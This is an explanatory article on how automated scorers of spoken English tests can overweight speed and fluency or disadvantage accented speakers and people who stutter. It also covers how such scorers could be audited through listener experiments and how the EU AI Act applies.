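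Other programs look for abnormal answers. Gao, Gales and Xu (2024), in *Detecting Aberrant Responses in Automated L2 Spoken English Assessment*, trained two detectors on answers from Linguaskill Business, one using measured features and the other using BERT. The targets included incomprehensible speech and nonsensical answers, which were rare overall but more common among people with low proficiency. Both detectors were effective, and adding the feature-based one significantly improved the accuracy of Linguaskill's scorer. But neither of these categories covers a coached speaker who talks clearly about the right subject.

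Pearson introduced a detector for memorised answers in 2022. It compares each answer with known templates and also takes into account how much original material the answer contains and how coherent it is. The detector gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, and answers above a threshold get a score of zero. To check the speaking version, Pearson had two people judge 1,000 answers. They agreed on 823, and the detector flagged none of the answers that both had accepted.

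This is a good result for honest test takers, but it leaves out the 177 answers on which the two people disagreed, which are probably the hardest to judge. Hughes and Clesham also don't report how many memorised spoken answers the program missed.

Pearson has published a miss rate for a similar detector that checks essays. In *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested the detector on 106 essays, 55 of which human experts had labelled as heavily templated.

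| Experts' label | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Heavily templated | 32 | 23 |
| Little or no templating, or only some | 0 | 51 |

The detector flagged 58% of the heavily templated essays and none of the 51 others. But 51 is a small sample. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of such essays would still have about a 7% chance of flagging none of them (0.95 to the power of 51).

A detector that misses 42% of templates can still discourage people from using them. Suppose a weak writer would get 40% of the marks for an honest essay, 80% for an undetected template and zero for a detected one. With a 58% chance of detection, the template would average 34% (0.42 × 80), which is less than the honest essay would get. If the chance of detection fell to 30%, the template would average 56%, and the writer would gain by using it.

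After Pearson released its first essay detector, the share of essays it flagged declined steadily. Online forums and influencers had noticed that the "algorithm had changed", and people had moved to new templates. Detection jumped after each update, then declined again. More encouragingly, Samant and colleagues found that online videos increasingly told people that full credit required addressing the question and writing correct English.

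ETS has also developed a detector for speech. *AutoSSD*, by Fauss, Hao and colleagues, describes a system that looks for similarities between spoken responses to find people reciting prepared scripts. Comparing answers can reveal a script that an individual examiner would miss. Samant and colleagues report that raters often give a template the benefit of the doubt the first time, and recognise it only after seeing nearly identical wording several times.

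### Fluent answers with little to say

A test taker might answer a question about city life with "Cities are good, and I like good cities, because a good city is good for people." The answer is on topic, original and easy to transcribe, but it says almost nothing. The table shows how three defences would probably handle this and other answers, judging by how each one works.

| Answer about city life | Relevance check | Template detector | Human mark for content |
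|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised speech about football | Should catch it | Catches it if the script is known | Low |
| Memorised template with "cities" in the gaps | May miss it | Catches it if the template is known | Low if little is original |
| New but empty talk about cities | Misses it | Misses it | Low |
| Sensible answer, spoken artificially fast | Has no reason to flag it | Has no reason to flag it | Unaffected |

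Automatic content features could help detect empty talk, but only if they measure more than the presence of relevant words. A scorer that counts words related to cities would give the example above a high score. Developers can also make padding less rewarding by penalising a scorer for relying on length, as in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*.

Human marking is the best of these defences against empty speech, and Pearson has expanded it. In 2024, Pearson announced that people would join the program in marking the content of two PTE speaking tasks, describing an image and retelling a lecture. The human markers also see whether the template detector found significant, some, or little to no evidence of memorised material.

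Pearson (2025) announced two more speaking tasks, in which test takers respond to a situation and summarise a group discussion. People mark the content of these tasks as well. New tasks make old templates less useful, at least for a while, but Hughes and Clesham expect highly motivated test takers to learn to game the new tasks over time.

Pearson tried human content marking in a field test with 998 people. Their speaking scores with and without it correlated at 0.95, so human marking made little difference to most people's rank. The correlation is weaker evidence about people who rely on templates, because a few large score changes would hardly affect it. People in a field test also have less reason to use templates than those who need a score for a visa. The raters didn't see the detector's evidence, so they may have missed templates that raters would catch now.

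Human marking of PTE also has a more basic limit, because the program still sets the marks for fluency and pronunciation. Suppose a task offers up to five marks each for content, fluency and pronunciation. Someone who talks smoothly but says very little gets one for content and five for each of the others, a total of 11. Someone who gives a full, thoughtful answer hesitantly gets five for content and three for each of the others, also 11. The human rater's low content mark doesn't reduce the first speaker's marks for delivery. Whether this is fair depends on how much the test's makers meant delivery to count.

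Tests that send only some answers to human raters also have to choose the right ones. A clear, well-rehearsed answer may not lower the TOEFL engine's confidence, so a rater might hear it only as part of a random sample. Linguaskill sends very high machine scores to examiners, which should catch some people whose delivery earned them a top mark, but would be less likely to catch someone whose score rose from low to average.

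### Practising speed can improve real fluency

Coaches can fairly reply that finding words quickly is part of speaking a language well, and that people get better at it by speaking. Someone who describes a picture aloud every day for a month may well improve their English, even if they only want a better fluency mark. Set phrases can be legitimate too. Hughes and Clesham point out that essays need some common phrases to hold them together.

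Zou and colleagues describe three kinds of test preparation, which Messick distinguished in 1982. The first raises scores by improving the ability being tested. The second raises them by removing obstacles unrelated to that ability, such as anxiety or unfamiliar tasks. For example, a person who has never spoken to a computer for exactly 40 seconds might do badly the first time, and practice would make their score more accurate. The third raises scores without improving the ability or removing an unfair obstacle, which makes the scores less accurate.

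It can be hard to tell whether test takers who raised their scores also improved their language. *Exploring AI-Enabled Test Practice, Affect, and Test Outcomes in Language Assessment* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that preparation can reduce anxiety, increase confidence and improve scores. Gong mentions a 2017 survey of 1,500 Chinese TOEFL test takers in which taking ETS's online practice tests was the only preparation activity that significantly predicted scores. Test takers who used them may have improved their English, become more comfortable with the test or learned what SpeechRater rewards, or they may have had better English to begin with.

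How people speak outside the rehearsed tasks would better indicate whether their language has improved. Two hypothetical learners each raise their speech rate from 2.25 to 2.65 syllables per second on practice questions. The first now finds words faster. She pauses less often within clauses, makes no more mistakes than before, and keeps most of the gain when she talks about an unfamiliar subject. She also names pictures and builds sentences faster on separate tests.

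The second learner has memorised useful openings and trained himself not to stop between sentences. When he gets an unfamiliar question, he either slows down to his old speed or keeps going with vaguer words and more mistakes. His results on the picture and sentence tests haven't changed. A scorer that used only speech rate would give both learners the same increase on the practice questions. Examiners would be more likely to tell them apart by listening to their answers to new questions without knowing who had been coached, especially if they marked language and delivery separately.

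## Who is scored wrongly when delivery and ability come apart?

Coached test takers may sound better than their English is. In 2017, Louise Kennedy, an Irish vet, complained of the opposite problem. She was a native English speaker with two degrees and had worked in Australia for two years when she took PTE Academic as part of her plan to stay. She needed 79 out of 90 for speaking and scored 74. The New Daily's *Automated English test for visa applicants fails native speakers* (2017) quotes her as saying there was "obviously a flaw in their computer software".

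Australia accepts Irish nationals as competent in English without a test, but Kennedy took one to earn extra visa points, according to SBS's *Irish vet fails oral English test for 'impossible' skilled visa application*. She had 45 of the 60 points required. "Proficient" English would have added 10, leaving her five short, while "superior" English would have added 20. She applied instead for a spousal visa, which cost $7,000 rather than $3,670.

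### What Pearson said, and what one case can show

Pearson denied any fault in the test or its software, according to The Irish Times' *Irish vet fails oral English test for Australian visa*. Sasha Hampson, Pearson's head of English in the region, told The New Daily that the government required only 65 points in the test, that Kennedy must have needed more for unrelated reasons, and that 74 was well within the range for a native speaker. In SBS's *'Shocked' Irish vet denied visa after failing oral English test*, Hampson would not comment on individual cases but said that PTE Academic was more reliable than other major English tests, and that the program was not affected by a test taker's appearance or personality, or by fatigue. Human raters had marked nearly 400,000 spoken answers during its development. Pearson also offered Kennedy a free resit.

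These are reasonable points, but they don't show that 74 was the right score. A reliable test gives a person similar scores on different occasions, and a program that always marked down an Irish accent could do that. Impartial scoring can also be wrong. Allison Koenecke, a researcher at Cornell Tech, says in Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* that using one speech recognition model for everyone seems fair, but a biased model will still lead to different outcomes for different people.

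The case doesn't show that the program was wrong either. The test included describing an image and summarising a lecture, which native speakers can do badly. Kennedy may also have had a poor microphone or an unlucky day. If her scores over many attempts averaged 80, with a standard deviation of 4, she would get 74 or less about 7% of the time. Newspapers don't report on native speakers who pass, so we can't tell from this story how often they fail.

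The New Daily also describes a former radio newsreader, born in Singapore, who needed the test to register as a nurse. She scored 90 for listening and writing but 62 for speaking. That 28-point gap is harder to attribute to chance. A scorer that penalised the rhythm of Singapore English could have lowered her score, but so could many other things. Neither story includes the recording or a human mark for it, which would be much better evidence than the speaker's background.

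Hampson's remark about the native range implies that some native speakers fall short of "superior" English. That is defensible if they are worse at explaining or summarising, but not if they only have a different accent or pace. The Department of Home Affairs still sets a threshold for "superior" English. According to its *Superior English* page, PTE Academic tests taken since 7 August 2025 require a speaking score of 88, although the page notes that the test and its scores have changed.

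### Stuttering and other speech impairments

Stuttering separates delivery from knowledge of a language more clearly than an accent does. It affects about 1% of people, according to Apple. *STEAMROLLER* (2026), a paper on speech recognition for people who stutter, lists five types of stuttering: blocks, prolonged sounds, repeated sounds, repeated words or phrases, and interjections. During a block, people know the word they want but cannot get it out.

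A program could easily mistake a silent block in the middle of a clause for a search for vocabulary. Prolonged sounds would lower articulation rate, the timing measure with the best support. Suppose speaker B from the earlier example, who produced 45 syllables in 20 seconds with two pauses, also had four additional one-second silent blocks, all in the middle of runs.

| Measure | Speaker B | Speaker B with four blocks |
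|---|---|---|
| Total time | 20 s | 24 s |
| Speech rate | 2.25 per second | 1.88 per second |
| Articulation rate | 2.5 per second | 2.5 per second |
| Pause ratio | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Mean length of run | 15 syllables | 6.4 syllables |

The words are the same, but three of the four fluency measures get worse.

In *Use of Automated Scoring in Spoken Language Assessments*, Loukina and Buzick (2017) found that SpeechRater tended to give higher scores than human raters did to two groups of speakers with documented or suspected impairments. They compared human and SpeechRater scores for six TOEFL answers per person. One group had documented speech or hearing impairments and received accommodations. The other consisted of people whose answers human raters had passed to a scoring leader because they heard signs of a speech impairment.

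Speech recognition probably contributed, since the recogniser made more errors on these groups' speech in a smaller subsample. Recognition errors can also help a speaker if the recogniser replaces unclear speech with plausible words. *Mitigating Gender and L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment* (Kwako, 2023) cites an internal study in which SpeechRater missed 70% of non-native speakers' grammatical errors.

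The machine scores were not necessarily too high, since the human raters may have marked people down for the impairment itself. The study was also small and covered several kinds of impairment, so the machine could have marked down people who stutter even though its scores were higher than the human raters' on average.

### What accommodations can fix

IELTS describes an accommodation as a change to the standard test's content, format, delivery or scoring. Online advice for test takers mostly concerns extra time and telling the test centre in advance. The preparation company Magoosh says in *TOEFL Tuesday* that a doctor's diagnosis may get people extra time for TOEFL speaking questions. The course provider Guided eLearning, in its 2025 page *Will it affect my Speaking score if I have a stammer*, recommends telling the IELTS test centre about a stammer beforehand so that the centre can take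 it into account in scoring. Neither company runs the test it describes.

Extra time and adjusted scoring solve different problems. Four more seconds would let speaker B finish the answer, but the speech rate would still be 1.88 and the pause ratio 0.25. A human examiner can disregard the blocks, but a program would need a separate rule for them, or its provider would have to send the recording to a person.

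*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), on AI-run spoken exams in university courses, warns that a live oral exam rewards fast talkers and can disadvantage students who stutter or are thinking in a second language. It recommends adjustable time limits and pacing, a choice of voice and speed for the AI examiner, an ungraded practice run, and a text-based alternative. Most of these would also suit a language test, except the text-based alternative, which would remove the speaking.

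### Comparing people of equal ability

A provider could check the scores of people who stutter, among other groups, but providers more often compare test takers by gender or first language. A difference between two groups' average scores, which testing specialists call impact, is weak evidence of unfairness because one group may know more English. Differential functioning is a difference in scores between people from different groups who have the same ability.

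To measure it, researchers sort people into levels of proficiency using other evidence, then compare the groups within each level. Kwako uses the formula

z = Σ wⱼ(Fⱼ − Rⱼ) ÷ s,

where Fⱼ and Rⱼ are the two groups' average scores at level j, wⱼ is the share of group F at that level, and s is the standard deviation of scores. Under a system that ETS uses, an effect below 0.17 is weak, one from 0.17 to 0.25 is moderate, and anything larger is strong.

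Here is an invented example with two levels.

| | Group F | Group R |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group at lower level | 40% | 50% |
| Average score at lower level | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Share of group at higher level | 60% | 50% |
| Average score at higher level | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Average score of whole group | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Groups F and R have the same average score, so comparing averages would not reveal that members of F score 0.2 points lower than equally proficient members of R. If the standard deviation is 1.1, z is −0.18, a moderate effect. The gap could arise if group F knew more English but habitually spoke more slowly, and the scorer rewarded speed.

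Even a matched comparison of first-language groups can miss a scorer's reliance on delivery, because people with the same first language differ in how fast they talk and how often they say "um". Suppose 1% of every language group stutters and a scorer lowers those people's scores by one standard deviation. Every group's average then falls by the same 0.01 standard deviations, so an analysis by first language would find no differential functioning, even though everyone who stutters received a score that was far too low.

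### Biased transcripts without biased scores

Kwako applied this method to ELPA21, a US school test of English, using answers from 15,000 pupils in grades 2–3 and 9–12. The pupils were divided into ten first-language groups, some of which combined related languages. Each pupil answered three speaking questions, and human raters scored the answers.

Kwako first typed out what 1,000 of the pupils said and compared it with the output of Amazon's speech recogniser. Kwako measured the recogniser's word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. After adjusting for proficiency, Kwako found that the recogniser made more errors than average for Vietnamese speakers in grades 9–12 and fewer for Arabic speakers. Error rates did not differ significantly by gender.

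Kwako then trained BERT on the transcripts and human scores of half the pupils and tested it on the other half. To compare pupils of equal ability, Kwako used their results in reading, listening and writing. This avoids treating human speaking scores as correct, which was a weakness of the check that found bias in Duolingo's pronunciation scorer.

In grades 9–12, the human scores already showed moderate differential functioning by first language, averaging 0.196 standard deviations across nine comparisons with Spanish speakers. BERT added 0.025, or about 13%. Pupils from nearly all the other language backgrounds scored higher than Spanish speakers with the same results in the rest of the test. Kwako ruled out transcription as the source of the differences because Vietnamese speakers had an advantage despite less accurate transcripts, and because human and machine scores followed almost the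 same pattern.

BERT increased the group differences most clearly on the longest question, where it also agreed with human raters better than they agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.885, compared with 0.841). So even a scorer that agrees this well with human raters can slightly increase a group difference in the human scores.

The pupils' accents and pauses can't have affected BERT directly, because its input was only words, and Kwako had removed hesitations such as "um". The input still reflected the length of each answer, and group differences in the human scores were larger on questions that called for longer answers. But Kwako could not identify the cause of these differences. Some pupils may have had fewer chances to practise speaking English than reading it, in which case a lower speaking score would be accurate.

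Kwako tried to remove the differences by averaging each pupil's BERT score with a score predicted from the pupil's reading, listening and writing results. The differences shrank as the prediction got more weight and disappeared at 100%, but at that point the "speaking" score no longer depended on anything the pupil had said.

### Accents that people understand and machines don't

Transcription errors could do more harm in scorers other than BERT, which used only the recognised words. Some, such as Marchal and colleagues' model, also treat the recogniser's confidence as a measure of pronunciation, which makes sense only if speech that is hard for a machine to recognise is also hard for people to understand.

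*Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026) tested Apple's Siri and Google Assistant for accent bias on three sets of recordings. Two sets, one of 12 speakers and one of 60 people reading aloud, covered Chinese, Indian, Spanish and South African accents. The third set contained 40 TOEFL answers by speakers of Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Spanish. The assistants' accuracy varied with the speaker's first language, but five human experts who transcribed the TOEFL answers showed no such bias.

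In a January 2026 talk, *L2 Intelligibility in the Contexts of AI and Globalization*, Okim Kang, one of the researchers, reports that the assistants made especially many errors with Chinese accents and few with Indian and Spanish ones (Kang, 2026). Yet expert listeners could transcribe at least 85% of the speech in the recordings, so the assistants' errors with those Chinese speakers were a poor guide to how well people would understand them.

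The samples were small, and Siri and Google Assistant are consumer products. Test providers can train recognisers on learners' speech, as Cambridge's partners did for Linguaskill, so these recognisers may make fewer errors, and the errors may follow a different pattern. The results are a reason to check recogniser confidence separately for each accent, but they don't show that any particular test is biased.

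### When a group difference has another cause

Automated scorers tend to give fewer very high and very low scores than people do. This can produce group differences even in a scorer that ignores delivery. Suppose a program moves every score 20% of the way towards the overall average of 3. A group that averages 4 with human raters will average 3.8 with the program, and a group that averages 2 will get 2.2. The program will seem biased against the first group and in favour of the second.

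According to Kwako, Wang and colleagues found in 2018 that SpeechRater somewhat favoured certain first-language groups, and suggested a shortage of extreme scores as one explanation. The same shortage might have contributed to Loukina and Buzick's result, if the people with speech impairments had below-average human scores.

Matching people by ability doesn't always solve this problem, because reading and listening tests can't measure every aspect of speaking ability. Experiments in which speakers with different accents read the same script avoid the problem, since the language is identical.

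A smaller gap between groups doesn't prove that a scorer has improved. Kang describes unfinished work in which researchers tried to train an AI model to judge accented speech more fairly, using 40 recordings. The model's ratings of how easy the speakers were to understand rose for Chinese accents and fell for Indian ones, so the gap narrowed partly because one group was rated lower.

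## What evidence would settle the question for a given test?

A scorer gives delivery too much weight if a change in delivery affects the score more than it affects communication. Researchers can test this by changing the speed, pauses or stress of an answer while keeping the words the same. The machine's score should change no more than competent listeners' judgements of communication do.

Competent listeners are people like those the test taker will have to talk to, such as lecturers, other students or colleagues, including some who speak English as a second language. They should judge how well the speaker gets the message across, not how fluent the speech sounds, because comparing the automated scores with fluency ratings could make a scorer's heavy reliance on timing look justified. Fluency ratings are the right comparison only for a separate fluency mark.

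### The response ratio

A simple measure is the response ratio:

R = (change in machine score ÷ standard deviation of machine scores) ÷ (change in listeners' ratings ÷ standard deviation of listeners' ratings).

Suppose researchers remove the pauses within clauses from 100 answers, with these invented results.

| | Machine | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Average before the change | 3.20 | 6.00 |
| Average after the change | 3.50 | 6.30 |
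| Standard deviation | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Change in standard deviations | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.20 = 2, so the machine responds twice as strongly as the listeners.

Individual listeners disagree at random, which increases the standard deviation of their ratings and makes any change look smaller when it is measured in standard deviations. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, correct for this by multiplying the standard deviation of individual ratings by the square root of the correlation between two raters. If the listeners' standard deviation of 1.50 came from individual listeners whose ratings correlate at 0.49, the corrected figure is 1.50 × 0.7 = 1.05. The listeners' change is then 0.29 standard deviations, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.4.

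The ratio can also exceed 1 when the machine and the listeners add the same number of points, if the machine's scores are closer together than the listeners' scores. This is a real advantage for the test taker, because the same number of points moves them past more of the other test takers.

The ratio is misleading when listeners' ratings hardly change. If a longer pause between sentences lowers the machine's score by 0.02 standard deviations and the listeners' ratings by 0.002, the ratio is 10, but nobody's result would change much. Researchers should therefore also report the excess response, which is the machine's change minus the listeners' change. In the example with the corrected figure, the excess response is 0.40 − 0.29 = 0.11.

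### A factorial experiment

A scorer might respond reasonably to speed when the language is good but let speed make up for bad grammar. To detect this, researchers need a factorial experiment, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another. For a speaking test, it could work like this:

1. The researchers publish the cues they will test, the analysis they will use and the results that would count for or against the scorer.
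2. They take 100 real answers and write two versions of each, one with weak vocabulary and grammar and one with strong. Both versions express the same ideas in about the same number of syllables.
3. One person records both versions of an answer slowly and quickly, for example at 2.0 and 2.8 syllables per second, with every pause at the end of a clause. Different answers have different speakers, with a range of first languages.
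4. The same person makes two more recordings of the strong, slow version. One moves the pauses into the middle of clauses without changing their number or length. The other puts stress on the wrong syllables at the same speed.
5. Listeners judge all 600 recordings. Nobody hears two versions of the same answer or knows what the researchers changed.
6. The provider runs the recordings through the scorer that it uses in the real test.

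Each kind of judgement should come from a separate group of listeners. One group could rate how well the speaker communicates, while others write down the words they hear or answer questions about the content. In Pinget, Bosker and colleagues (2014), *Native Speakers’ Perceptions of Fluency and Accent in L2 Speech*, 20 people rated fluency and another 20 rated accent, and the two sets of ratings were only weakly related. If the same people had rated both, a halo effect could have made the ratings look more alike.

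People reading from a script may not sound like people thinking of an answer, so the researchers should repeat part of the study with edited recordings of real test takers. Editing has its own side effects, but a result that appears with both methods is unlikely to be due to the scripts or the editing.

The researchers then fit the same model to the machine's scores and the listeners' ratings:

score = a + b × language + c × speed + d × (language × speed) + differences between answers.

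Language is −½ for weak and +½ for strong, and speed is −½ for slow and +½ for fast, so b is the average effect of language and c is the average effect of speed. The interaction, d, is the effect of speed when the language is strong minus its effect when the language is weak.

The table gives invented results for two scorers, in standard deviations from the average.

| | Listeners | Scorer X | Scorer Y |
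|---|---|---|---|
| Weak language, slow | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Weak language, fast | −0.7 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Strong language, slow | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Strong language, fast | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average effect of language (b) | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Average effect of speed (c) | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Interaction (d) | 0.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

Scorer X has a response ratio of 3.3 for speed and 0.53 for language. It gives fast speakers with weak language higher scores than slow speakers with strong language, although listeners think the slow speakers communicate much better.

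Scorer Y has a ratio of exactly 1 for speed, so it would pass a test based on the average. It differs from the listeners only in the interaction between speed and language quality. When the language is weak, talking fast raises Scorer Y's scores by 0.8 and the listeners' by 0.2. When the language is strong, talking fast lowers Scorer Y's scores slightly.

### Setting the threshold and reading the results

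One possible limit for the excess response is 0.15 standard deviations. According to Casabianca and colleagues, test developers widely use this limit for a different quantity, the difference between average machine and human scores. A provider could argue for another limit, but it would have to do so before seeing the results.

The scorer passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the excess response is below 0.15, and fails if the whole interval is above it. If the interval includes 0.15, the result is inconclusive. If the excess response to speed varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.5, then 100 answers give a margin of error of about 0.10, so the scorer would pass with an average excess below about 0.05 and fail with one above about 0.25.

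The interaction is harder to measure because it is the difference between the two changes rather than their average. This doubles the margin of error if the changes vary independently, so getting the margin back to 0.10 would take 400 answers.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Machine and listeners respond about equally to every change | The scorer gives these cues about as much weight as communication justifies |
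| Machine responds more to speed at both levels of language | The scorer uses speed as a shortcut |
| Machine responds more to speed only when the language is weak | Fast delivery hides weak language |
| Machine score stays the same when misplaced stress makes words hard to recognise | The score underrepresents pronunciation |
| Machine's grammar or vocabulary mark rises with speed | That mark partly measures delivery |
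| Machine barely responds to language | The scorer is poor, even if its response to speed is reasonable |
| Ratings of communication rise with speed, but listeners understand no more | Listeners may be overrating smooth speech, so a ratio of 1 is weak support |

The experiment would cover only the speeds, accents and kinds of question that the researchers chose, so it would miss some problems. For example, a scorer that passes could still be unfair to people who stutter if none of the speakers do.

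### Do high scorers communicate well later?

Researchers could also follow test takers into university or work and check how well they communicate there. Isbell and Crowther found that both kinds of TOEFL speaking question were good indicators of performance on simulated and actual academic speaking tasks. Schmidgall and Powers (2020), in *Supplemental material for Predicting communicative effectiveness in the international workplace*, used judgements by people without linguistic training to evaluate scores on TOEIC Speaking, a test of workplace English.

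But a scorer that measured only speed could also predict success, since fast speakers tend to know more English. Researchers should therefore ask whether fast speakers do as well as their scores predict:

later communication = a + b × test score + c × speech rate.

If c is −0.15, with all variables in standard deviations, a student who speaks one standard deviation faster than another with the same test score communicates 0.15 standard deviations worse on average. That would suggest the score gives too much credit for speed.

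International teaching assistants would be a good group to study because their students could report how well they understood the classes or take a short quiz on them. Many universities use TOEFL speaking scores to decide who can teach, but Wagner (2016) notes in *A Study of the Use of the TOEFL iBT Test* that relatively few studies had examined whether the scores are valid for this purpose.

This check can miss a scorer that gives too much credit for speed. Test scores contain random error, and speech rate provides some extra information about ability, which pushes c upwards. Universities also reject many low scorers, which weakens the correlation between test scores and later communication. If that correlation were 0.50 among all applicants, it would be only about 0.33 among the top-scoring half. Grades are a particularly weak measure of success here, because a student can get good grades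 in mathematics while saying very little.

### A randomised coaching trial

A trial could show whether coaching raises scores, which interviews with people who retook a test can't. It would randomly assign volunteers to one of two courses of equal length. One course would teach them to speak faster and pause less, but no grammar or vocabulary. The other would only familiarise them with the test. Both groups would take the test before and after their course, with questions they had not practised.

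Both groups would also do a task that requires real communication, such as describing a route to a stranger who has to draw it on a map. The researchers could count the correct turns. If the delivery group's machine scores rise by 0.5 standard deviations more than the other group's, but its map-task results rise by only 0.1 standard deviations more, then most of the extra marks would have little to do with communicating better, at least on that task.

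Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% probability normally takes about 175 people per group. If scores before and after the course correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first score reduces this to about 63.

If coaching doesn't raise scores in a trial, the scorer may still reward faster speech, because the volunteers may not have learned to speak faster. The researchers should therefore also measure the volunteers' speech rate and pauses. Volunteers with no visa at stake may put in less effort than real test takers, and a trial of a two-week course can't measure the effect of six months of coaching.

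### Timing in the first language

Some people speak slowly in every language, so researchers could record test takers in their first language too. If two people do equally well on other English tests, but one habitually speaks more slowly, the automated scorer should not lower that person's score by more than listeners would.

De Jong and colleagues used first-language recordings to correct measures of fluency in Dutch. To check a scorer, it would make more sense to leave the scores uncorrected and estimate how strongly first-language speed predicts them among people with the same English ability. Researchers would then compare this with the effect of first-language speed on listeners' ratings.

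Languages differ in their typical timing, so the comparison should be between people with the same first language. In *Exploring the Influence of Individual Speaking Style*, Handley, Andringa and Wang studied 61 Chinese learners who did an English speaking task twice, six months apart, to estimate how much their fluency reflected personal style, patterns carried over from Chinese, and proficiency in English. Repeated recordings help to distinguish a speaker's lasting habits from a poor performance on a single day.

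This control can't detect a speaking style that someone uses only in English, such as a coached one. First-language speed may also be related to education or general verbal ability, so some of its effect on the score could be legitimate.

### What existing frameworks ask for

The basic idea is compatible with established guidance. Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, called in 2012 for five kinds of evidence:

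- the fit between what the scorer can do and the purpose of the test
- agreement with human scores
- relationships with independent measures
- consistency across different tasks and versions of the test
- consequences for test takers as a whole and for particular groups

A factorial experiment would provide evidence of fit, and a study of later communication would provide an independent measure. In practice, though, test providers often decide whether to use a scorer based on its agreement with human raters. Casabianca and colleagues report three common rules of thumb. Machine scores should correlate with human scores at 0.70 or more, the machine's agreement with a human should be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans, and average machine and human scores should differ by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

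A scorer can meet these rules and still leave much of the variation in human scores unexplained. Suppose two human raters' scores correlate at 0.78, the machine's scores correlate with one rater's at 0.70, and the averages are the same. Correcting for random disagreement between the raters gives a correlation of 0.70 ÷ √0.78 = 0.79 between the machine's scores and the raters' consensus. The machine's scores then account for 63% of the variance in the consensus. The other 37% is large enough that the machine could be missing part of the ability or rewarding something irrelevant.

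Casabianca and colleagues explore a measure that makes this correction and also penalises scores that are too high, too low or too spread out. On one test question they mention, a scorer got only 0.25 out of 1 on this measure, even though its quadratic weighted kappa was 0.86. The measure is an improvement, but it still treats the human consensus as correct.

The main professional guidance in the United States is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which AERA, APA and NCME published jointly in 2014. It advises test developers to consider rival explanations for scores, including the possibility that a test measures more or less than its construct. One such explanation is that the scorer mostly rewards speed, which the factorial experiment can test. Burstein and LaFlair, who both work for Duolingo, discuss the *Standards* alongside principles for responsible AI in *Where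 Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024). ETS hopes its own guidance, *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), which covers spoken answers, will help set norms for the wider industry.

Providers of speaking tests mostly publish descriptions of the scoring, figures on agreement with human raters and some comparisons between groups. None of these gives a response ratio.

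### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement. It sets rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, several of which involve education, employment and migration. A 2026 amendment postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October, European standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

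It is not yet certain which language tests the rules will cover. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include many examples from education and visa processing, but none is a commercial language test for admission or visas. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

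The case for treating tests used in university admissions as high-risk is fairly strong. High-risk uses include assessing what level of education a person can access, and the European Commission mentions skill assessments that determine eligibility for a course. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the scoring of exams as an example. The draft also excludes an app that gives learners feedback on pronunciation, partly because teachers don't use it to assess language proficiency, whereas an admissions test does assess proficiency. However, the education rules cover only AI intended for use within educational institutions or in their context, and a provider might argue that a private company's test taken at home falls outside both.

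Tests that companies sell for recruitment are probably covered too, since evaluating job candidates is a high-risk use. It is less clear whether visa tests are covered. The relevant rule applies to AI that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to help examine applications. That could include a test that a company runs for a government, but a government that only accepts a private certificate may not count as using the scorer. The European Commission lists software that analyses recorded speech to work out where an applicant comes from, but that is a different task from grading English.

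Adding human markers would not by itself exempt a test, because the classification depends on the AI's intended purpose. Even a high-risk classification would not necessarily lead to an experiment on delivery. Providers must make sure their systems perform accurately and as intended, and must assess and reduce risks to people's rights. A provider might try to meet the accuracy requirement with agreement figures alone, unless the unfinished standards or the authorities require more. The Act would also not protect someone in India who takes a test for an Australian visa.

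### Cost, secrecy and security

The factorial experiment would be fairly cheap. Having ten people rate each of the 600 recordings would take 100 hours at one minute per rating, and having three more people transcribe each recording would take 150 hours at five minutes per transcript. At $30 an hour, the total is $7,500, or $30,000 with four times as many answers, plus the cost of writing and recording the answers. A coaching trial or a study that follows people for years would cost much more, but a provider would not need to repeat those every time it updated the scorer.

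A more serious objection is that providers want to keep their scoring methods secret from competitors and coaches. An independent auditor could send in recordings, receive scores and publish only the response ratios and their margins of error, without seeing the formula or the network. To protect the questions still in use, the recordings could answer questions that the provider has retired.

Publishing even the ratios might help coaches. If an audit showed that speaking faster raised scores three times as much as it should, test takers would rush. Before publishing, the auditor could give the provider a few months to fix the fault, for example by retraining the scorer with a penalty like the one in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*. Keeping the fault secret indefinitely would mainly benefit people who could afford coaches good enough to discover it.

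The audit would also need protection from the provider. The auditor, not the provider, should choose the recordings, and the contract should require publication whatever the result. The auditor could confirm that the provider has supplied the real scorer by using it to rescore some recent test answers, with the test takers' permission, and checking that the marks match the official ones. After an update, the auditor could run the same 600 recordings through the new version and reuse the listeners' judgements. The provider must not keep copies of the recordings, because a developer who trained the scorer on them could pass the next audit without fixing anything.
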